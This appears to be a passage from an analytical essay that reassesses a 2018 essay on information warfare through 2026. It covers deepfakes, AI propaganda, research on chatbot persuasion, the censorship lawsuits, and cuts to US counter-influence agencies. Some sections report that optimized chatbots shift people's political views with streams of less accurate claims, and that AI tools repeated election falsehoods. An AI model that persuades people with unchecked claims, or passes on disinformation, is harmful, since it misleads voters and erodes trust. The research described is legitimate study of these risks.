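DiResta's warning about the "discrediting of the actual truth by insinuation" was not new in November 2018. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had named the problem the "liar's dividend" in a paper they posted that summer. The term refers to the advantage a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake once fakes are common.

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, rumors spread online that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. He posted a video to show that he was alive, but then faced doubts about whether the video was real. The essay had predicted this kind of debate over authenticity. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts 'Proof of Life' Video* (2026), said that "verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it."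 The case differs somewhat from the liar's dividend, because Netanyahu was telling the truth and the doubt worked against him. Fittarelli also said that the risk "cuts both ways," since Citizen Lab had earlier found an Israeli-backed campaign using AI-generated videos to encourage Iranians to overthrow their government.

The best experimental evidence on the liar's dividend only partly supports the essay. In *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the American Political Science Review, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno report five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people real scandals involving politicians, and in some versions the politician then dismissed the story as misinformation. This lie won back some support when people had read about the scandal, and it worked better than apologizing or staying silent, but it largely failed when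 they had watched the scandal on video, the medium DiResta was most worried about. The researchers collected the data between 2020 and 2022, when convincing fake video was rare, and the result might well be different now.

The last step in the forecast, from skepticism to rival "thought oligarchs," is the hardest to test. DiResta noted in January 2026 that 70 percent of people in the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, were hesitant to trust "the other side," but that figure doesn't show whom they trust instead or whether deepfakes played a part. In Gallup's polling of Americans, the share with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the news media fell from 76 percent in 2018 to 51 percent in September 2025 among Democrats, and from 21 percent to 8 percent among Republicans. The gap between the parties narrowed over that period. These results fit her prediction of chronic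 skepticism. They don't show trust moving to partisan authorities, although the political influencers she later described in *Invisible Rulers* are plausible candidates for that role.

### Propaganda that nobody mistakes for real

The essay assumes that AI-generated video will matter because people might believe it, but some of the most successful AI propaganda of 2026 consisted of cartoons. During the war, the Explosive News Team, which 404 Media (2026) describes as Iran-based propagandists, released videos in the style of LEGO films that mocked Trump and Netanyahu. Millions of people watched one set to a catchy rap about Trump being a loser. Analysts told the Associated Press that memes like these appeared to come from groups linked to the Iranian government (Fortune, 2026).

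The animations didn't depend on viewers believing the toy figures were real, so a tool for detecting deepfakes would have been useless against them. In earlier wars, enemy propaganda leaflets and radio broadcasts mostly targeted soldiers abroad and seldom reached the American public. 404 Media argues that the speed and scale are new. A small team can now make lavish animation while the news is still fresh and send it straight to American phones.

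The White House was also making propaganda videos. In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, an analyst named Brooking describes them as fast-cut montages that mixed in video game imagery and occasionally used AI. He thought they had no story, only explosions and an implied threat of more, and he considered the LEGO videos the real innovation.

DiResta revised her account in an essay for TIME on 2 April 2026. According to Boston Global Forum's *When Virality Is The Message* (2026), she argued that the aim of AI propaganda is now often virality itself, and that people share it because it is funny, shocking or familiar, whether or not they believe it. This is a substantial change from the 2018 essay, in which combatants win territory by winning minds. It also makes success easier to claim, because a video can entertain millions of viewers without persuading them. An American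 who already opposed the war, for example, could enjoy the rap without changing any opinion.

### Persuasion by chatbot

The strongest evidence that AI can change minds comes from private conversations, a setting the essay didn't foresee. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* in Science. They ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the average conversation moved people about 9 points toward the model's position, and a version optimized for persuasion moved them about 16. Among the participants they contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

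The models persuaded mostly by supplying large numbers of factual claims. Training a model for persuasion made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. These findings support the fear that people will give way to a stream of plausible claims they have no time to check, and count against the popular fear that AI will find each person's psychological weak spot.

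A companion study in Nature, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested AI persuasion in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the estimated effect of television advertisements in earlier campaigns. In Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. In Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand's *Scaling Laws* (2026), David Rand, one of the study's researchers, discussed this work with DiResta. They also discussed experiments in which chatbots durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by giving them evidence, which suggests that AI persuasion can correct false beliefs as well as spread them.

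These are large effects by the standards of political persuasion, but the researchers recruited and paid people to sit through a conversation about politics. A covert operator has to attract strangers who can scroll away, keep them talking, and avoid suspension. The data center accounts that Linvill found had attracted no replies. In a real campaign, the other side also argues back, possibly with its own chatbot. Even if one conversation in 25 won a vote, a campaign would need 250,000 conversations to gain 10,000 votes.

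Operators can avoid this problem if they get their material into a chatbot that people already use. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, who used to direct the US government's center on foreign influence, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's falsehoods. She thinks this gives a campaign more credibility than any social media post could.

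The essay's AI paragraph opens with a general claim that applies to chatbots better than anything the essay says about deepfakes: "Algorithmic distribution systems will always be co-opted." DiResta was thinking of feeds and trending lists, which show false stories to people who did not ask for them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumor is true wants an answer, and is probably more inclined to believe the one they get.

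## Were democracies' defenses as weak as it said, and what became of its remedies?

California's bot law, DiResta's main example of a digital Maginot line, was even narrower than she described. Governor Jerry Brown signed Senate Bill 1001 in September 2018, and it took effect the following July. It bans using a bot to sell something or influence a vote by misleading someone in California about the bot's artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive them about the content of a message. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers only platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, and an account counts as a bot only if almost none of its activity comes from a person. An early draft would have required platforms to investigate reports of bots. Legislators dropped that requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people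 would use it to silence real users.

SB 1001 has led to no prominent case in seven years. It gives private citizens no explicit right to sue, which leaves enforcement largely to the state attorney general. A 2025 bill, AB 410, proposed requiring bots to identify themselves when they first contact someone. SB 243, a separate 2025 law on companion chatbots, is stronger because users who suffer harm can sue. DiResta was right that SB 1001 would not stop a foreign campaign. It could not be used against the Chinese team behind the data center posts, who worked abroad and were not asking for votes. A disclosure rule works better on a company that regulators can locate and that has a reputation to protect.

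### Agencies that could act

DiResta's claim that the most capable agencies were "prevented from finding and countering influence operations" was wrong, or at least out of date. In August 2018 Congress had authorized the military to disrupt Russian campaigns in foreign cyberspace, including attempts to influence American elections. In October The New York Times reported that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, was sending Russian operatives messages telling them it had identified them. On 6 November, the day of the midterms, Cyber Command cut off the IRA's internet access. The Washington Post revealed the shutdown in February 2019, so DiResta could not have known about it when she wrote the essay.

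American officials considered the operation a success. A Russian news site with ties to the IRA said the attack had damaged some equipment but had not stopped its work. Either way, the interruption was short. In March 2020 Facebook and Twitter removed a network that people in Ghana were running for Russians linked to the IRA. Cyber Command had shown that it could act but had not created the deterrence DiResta wanted.

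### What the platforms caught

Platforms have a better record than DiResta suggests when she accuses them of catching mediocre offenders and avoiding the worst ones. In August 2018, three months before the essay, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages in Myanmar, many of them belonging to the military, though the worst of the killing had happened a year earlier. By the end of 2022, its parent company, Meta, had by its own count taken down more than 200 covert networks from 68 countries. In 2023 it removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts belonging to a Chinese operation that it linked to law enforcement.

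These totals can't settle DiResta's complaint, because nobody can count the operations that platforms missed. Clumsy networks are easier to find, so they would fill even the most diligent company's transparency reports. Also, the Chinese operation was huge but had attracted very few real readers.

Her point about incentives has held up well. Twitter stopped cooperating with outsiders within a few months of Elon Musk buying it in October 2022. DiResta recounts that by early 2024 X had largely withdrawn from the arrangements technology companies used to warn each other about influence networks. Her team found dozens of accounts still active on X that Meta had already identified, including 81 with links to China.

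### Sharing information

The essay's most practical remedy was for governments, platforms and researchers to share information about threats. DiResta later helped build such a system at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, started in 2019. By 2024 the observatory had published more than 70 analyses of influence operations and platform takedowns. The platforms could see login patterns and internet addresses, while the researchers could follow a network across platforms and examine whether it had drawn any attention. According to DiResta, the researchers' evidence sometimes supported a platform's account of who was responsible and sometimes didn't.

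In July 2020 the Observatory, the University of Washington, the analysis company Graphika and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab formed the Election Integrity Partnership. Its analysts, mostly students, tracked rumors about voting and opened a "ticket," or case file, for each one. Outsiders could send tips, and DiResta says the partnership invited both major parties to do so. The analysts sometimes reported posts that seemed to break a platform's rules.

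DiResta, in *Corrections Are Censorship*, puts the total at roughly 4,800 web addresses, including 2,890 tweets. She says platforms took no action on about 65 percent, labeled about 25 percent and removed about 10 percent. The partnership's own 2021 report, *The Long Fuse*, gives the same figure for no action but puts labels at 21 percent and removals at 13 percent, which would mean about 600 removals rather than 500.

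The State Department's Global Engagement Center, whose job was to counter foreign propaganda, sent the partnership 15 relevant tips. By DiResta's count, 13 mentioned foreign state media, the partnership passed nine to a platform, and none included a request to remove anyone.

This was a modest version of what the essay had proposed. The proposal was meant to counter foreign governments and other organized attackers, but many of the rumors in 2020 came from Americans who believed them, or from American politicians and publishers. Once researchers began reporting those posts, the essay's free-speech problem became a practical one.

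### Free speech in wartime

DiResta says that people are right to worry about silencing others, and she proposes no law against false speech. But she argues that a commitment to free speech that is admirable in peacetime becomes "a sucker position against adversarial psy-ops in wartime," because attackers know that democracies hesitate to remove posts. She wants an understanding of free speech "hardened" against permanent information war.

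Part of this is sensible, since nobody has a right to be amplified by a trending algorithm. DiResta had argued in WIRED that August that free speech does not include free reach. But she also treats the claim that moderation is censorship as something combatants promote to keep their advantage. This makes a citizen who sincerely believes it look like an enemy or a dupe, and the essay gives no way to identify believers who are neither. The distinction between peacetime and wartime also offers little protection if, as she writes, the war is "unceasing."

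Some readers on Ribbonfarm immediately questioned who could be trusted with the power to restrict speech. Carlos Ramirez, who found the essay creepy, argued that no side cared enough about facts to be trusted to shape opinion by silencing people. Ramirez also quoted an account of how Weimar Germany's repeated prosecutions of the Nazi publisher Julius Streicher only made him more famous. Hal Morris replied that Weimar had done very little to restrain Nazi violence, which makes it a poor test of speech laws. Winter Pratt warned against building "China's dream infrastructure" when nobody knows who will win the next election.

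Amin, who expected any permanent agency to serve a faction, suggested a jury of randomly selected citizens whose names would stay secret for a time. The closest existing system is X's Community Notes. Users write corrections, and X displays one only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. This rule makes the system hard for one side to capture but slow to settle the most divisive arguments. In June 2026 a false rumor spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 votes. DiResta reported that users wrote fifty notes to debunk it and that X displayed none of them.

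Marcelo Rinesi had objected that the American government might be on the attacking side, and his objection applied to more than Trump's politics. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac vaccine during the pandemic. The campaign began under Trump and continued for some months under Joe Biden.

Three weeks after the essay appeared, the New York Times reported that a group of Democratic-leaning technologists had imitated Russian tactics in Alabama's 2017 special Senate election to hurt the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. They ran a Facebook page that posed as the work of conservative Alabamians. According to an internal report that the Times obtained, they also tried to make it look as if Russian bots were supporting Moore. Jonathon Morgan, the chief executive of New Knowledge, where DiResta worked, took part. He said that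 it was a small experiment and not an attempt to sway the election.

DiResta joined New Knowledge after the Alabama project. She told the Times that Morgan had asked her at the time to suggest online tactics to test, and that she had thought the project was about whether sensational news could build an audience for Facebook pages. She also said she disagreed with Democrats who wanted to fight fire with fire. The project cost about $100,000 and probably did not decide the race. Still, the essay's list of three kinds of combatant omits American professionals who run sockpuppets to help a mainstream party.

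### The censorship dispute

Jacob Siegel, a journalist and former army officer, made the broadest case against this field. His 2023 essay in Tablet, *A Guide to Understanding the Hoax of the Century*, argues that the US government used methods from the war on terror against its own citizens in the name of fighting disinformation. His 2026 book, *The Information State*, expands on this. The passages DiResta quotes from the book attack her and the Election Integrity Partnership, not the 2018 essay. DiResta's essay would have been better evidence for his argument, since it calls for a wartime doctrine and a strategy that joins the military, intelligence agencies and platforms.

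Siegel describes the partnership's round-the-clock monitoring and takedown requests, then writes that it classified 21,897,364 tweets as "misinformation incidents." DiResta replies that the figure comes from research done after the election, which counted tweets spreading the most viral rumors, and that reviewers mistook it for the number of tweets the partnership had reported to platforms. She is right about the figure, which *The Long Fuse* presents as research data. She says that The Free Beacon corrected its review, that The Baffler withdrew its review although she had asked only for a correction, and that Siegel accused her in The Free Press of censoring him.

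DiResta also says no government agency directed or funded the flagging. House Republicans published a July 2020 email in which the Atlantic Council's Graham Brookie wrote that the partners had set up the project "at the request of DHS/CISA." The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps states protect their election systems. *The Long Fuse* says the idea came from Stanford students who were interning at CISA. An agency can encourage a project without controlling it, but the close relationship that critics described was real.

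Two lawsuits then tested the claim of censorship. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, Judge Terry Doughty of Louisiana ordered much of the federal government in July 2023 to stop pressing platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court upheld part of the order. The Supreme Court threw out that part in June 2024, ruling that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue because they had not shown that the government had caused the platforms' decisions about their posts.

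The other case, *Hines v. Stamos*, was against the researchers. America First Legal, which Trump's adviser Stephen Miller founded, filed it in May 2023 for Jill Hines, a Louisiana activist against COVID-19 restrictions, and Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit. In December 2024, Doughty let the plaintiffs demand documents, which America First Legal called "a critical step forward."

The documents did not help Hines's case. Reason's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Lawsuit Over Facebook Removal* (2026) recounts that the Democratic National Committee sent the partnership more than 200 web pages and posts on 8 September 2020, including one post by Hines. The next day Facebook removed a different post of hers, which linked to an article called *Masks Don't Work*. Hines cited the timing as evidence that the partnership was behind the removal, but there was no sign that it had contacted Facebook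 about her, and it had marked her COVID-19 posts in its records as outside its work on elections.

Hoft had more evidence. Nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit, and in some of them the researchers had recommended that platforms remove posts, according to the ruling quoted in Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed*. Platforms sometimes acted on such reports and sometimes answered that a post broke no rules. Hoft could not show that the researchers had coerced anyone or had anything to do with Twitter's suspension of his account. Doughty dismissed the whole case on 1 July 2026. Hines appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against her on 24 November.

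DiResta (2026) writes in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the censorship theory has "lost in every court that has examined the evidence." This goes too far, since Doughty and the appeals court largely sided with the *Murthy* plaintiffs in 2023, and the final rulings rest on standing. Those rulings are strong evidence against the story of mass censorship, especially since the plaintiffs had a chance to look for proof, but they do not settle how closely officials should work with people who report citizens' posts.

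### The dismantling

Most of the system the researchers were defending was gone by the time they won in court. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the Observatory. Stanford denied that it was giving in to outside pressure and said the founding grants were running out. DiResta (2026), who lost her job, blames lawsuits, subpoenas and political pressure in *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*, and says the university spent millions on the case. Both explanations may be true, because a group under subpoena has trouble finding donors.

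The Global Engagement Center closed on 23 December 2024, while Biden was still president, after Congress let its authority expire. Trump signed an order against "federal censorship" on his first day back in office. On 5 February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. That month CISA also put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave and stopped funding a network that states used to share warnings about election threats. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had replaced the Global Engagement Center.

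In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the intelligence agencies' hub for tracking foreign influence campaigns. She moved its work to other parts of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). According to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to election threats*, Republicans supported the change because they thought the center's work had suppressed conservatives' speech. The United States had never had the unified strategy DiResta called for in 2018, but it had built several parts of one, and it lost most of them in fourteen months.

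The government still has some interest in the subject. In August 2026 a State Department official, Sarah Rogers, leaked documents that supposedly showed the Global Engagement Center censoring Americans by proxy. Five days later, DiResta notes, a contractor for the department advertised for researchers to analyze foreign propaganda and map networks of bots. Researchers have also won a court order temporarily blocking one of the department's policies against "censorship." A federal judge in Washington found that a research coalition was likely to show that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work on content moderation (Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*).

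### The 2026 midterms

The cuts had already taken effect by New York's mayoral election in November 2025. CNN (2026) reported that Chinese state media accounts amplified Trump's attacks on the eventual winner, Zohran Mamdani, while some pro-Iranian influencers called him a "Zionist apologist."

Before the 2026 midterms, Russian operatives spread false stories about Democratic candidates, AI-altered videos of celebrities and posts that imitated real news outlets, according to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). Intelligence agencies were still monitoring such efforts, and in October they sent Congress a classified assessment, which two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, described to reporters. Matishak (2026) reports in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* that the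 assessment found Russia was trying to harm the Democrats and weaken confidence in the vote. China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts, but no country was trying to hack election systems.

The government had been much more open two years earlier. On 1 November 2024, ODNI, the FBI and CISA publicly blamed Russia for a fake video of supposed Haitians voting illegally in Georgia (ODNI 2024), and they issued another warning three days later. Voters could check who was making the accusation and on what authority. In 2026 the same kind of warning came from politicians whose own party was the target, which made it easier for other voters to dismiss.

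*Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also described weakening cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry. But Warner and Himes said they had better access to intelligence under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton (DiMolfetta's *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*, 2026).

The two Democrats also asked Clayton and the CIA's director to be available on Election Day in case Trump made unfounded claims about the vote. In a televised address in July, Trump had accused China of trying to influence the 2020 election, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* points out that the conduct he cited was the legal acquisition of voter rolls. Eight years after Rinesi's comment, members of the congressional intelligence committees were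 planning for a president who might be on the attacking side.

### A defense that can survive an election

France, by contrast, created an agency under the prime minister in July 2021, called VIGINUM, to look for foreign interference online. It checks publicly available posts for signs of foreign involvement and artificial amplification. It does not remove anything itself, and an ethics committee that includes a judge and outside experts monitors its work. Its narrow role and this oversight answer part of Amin's objection. In May 2025 VIGINUM published an analysis of 77 operations by the Russian campaign Storm-1516. The campaign continued after this exposure, but the French public had an official account of what it was doing.

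France can also rely on EU regulation. Neil Andersen, another early reader of the essay, had warned that a purely national response to an international problem would leave "a virtual Ardennes." The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks to elections and give researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

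The Maginot comparison does not fit events in the United States very well. Germany went around the French forts, whereas American officials closed their own units while Russia was still using the methods those units had been tracking. Paula Johnson noticed this weakness the day the essay appeared, writing that France had built its line in good faith and doubting that the Trump administration would invest in any defense at all.

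The Maginot Line image does fit in one way, because the people who built the American defenses aimed them at foreign governments and left them vulnerable to domestic politics. The Observatory depended on grants, the Global Engagement Center on a law with an expiry date, and the FBI task force on the goodwill of whoever ran the Justice Department. VIGINUM has a similar weakness, since a government decree created it and a future government could repeal that decree.
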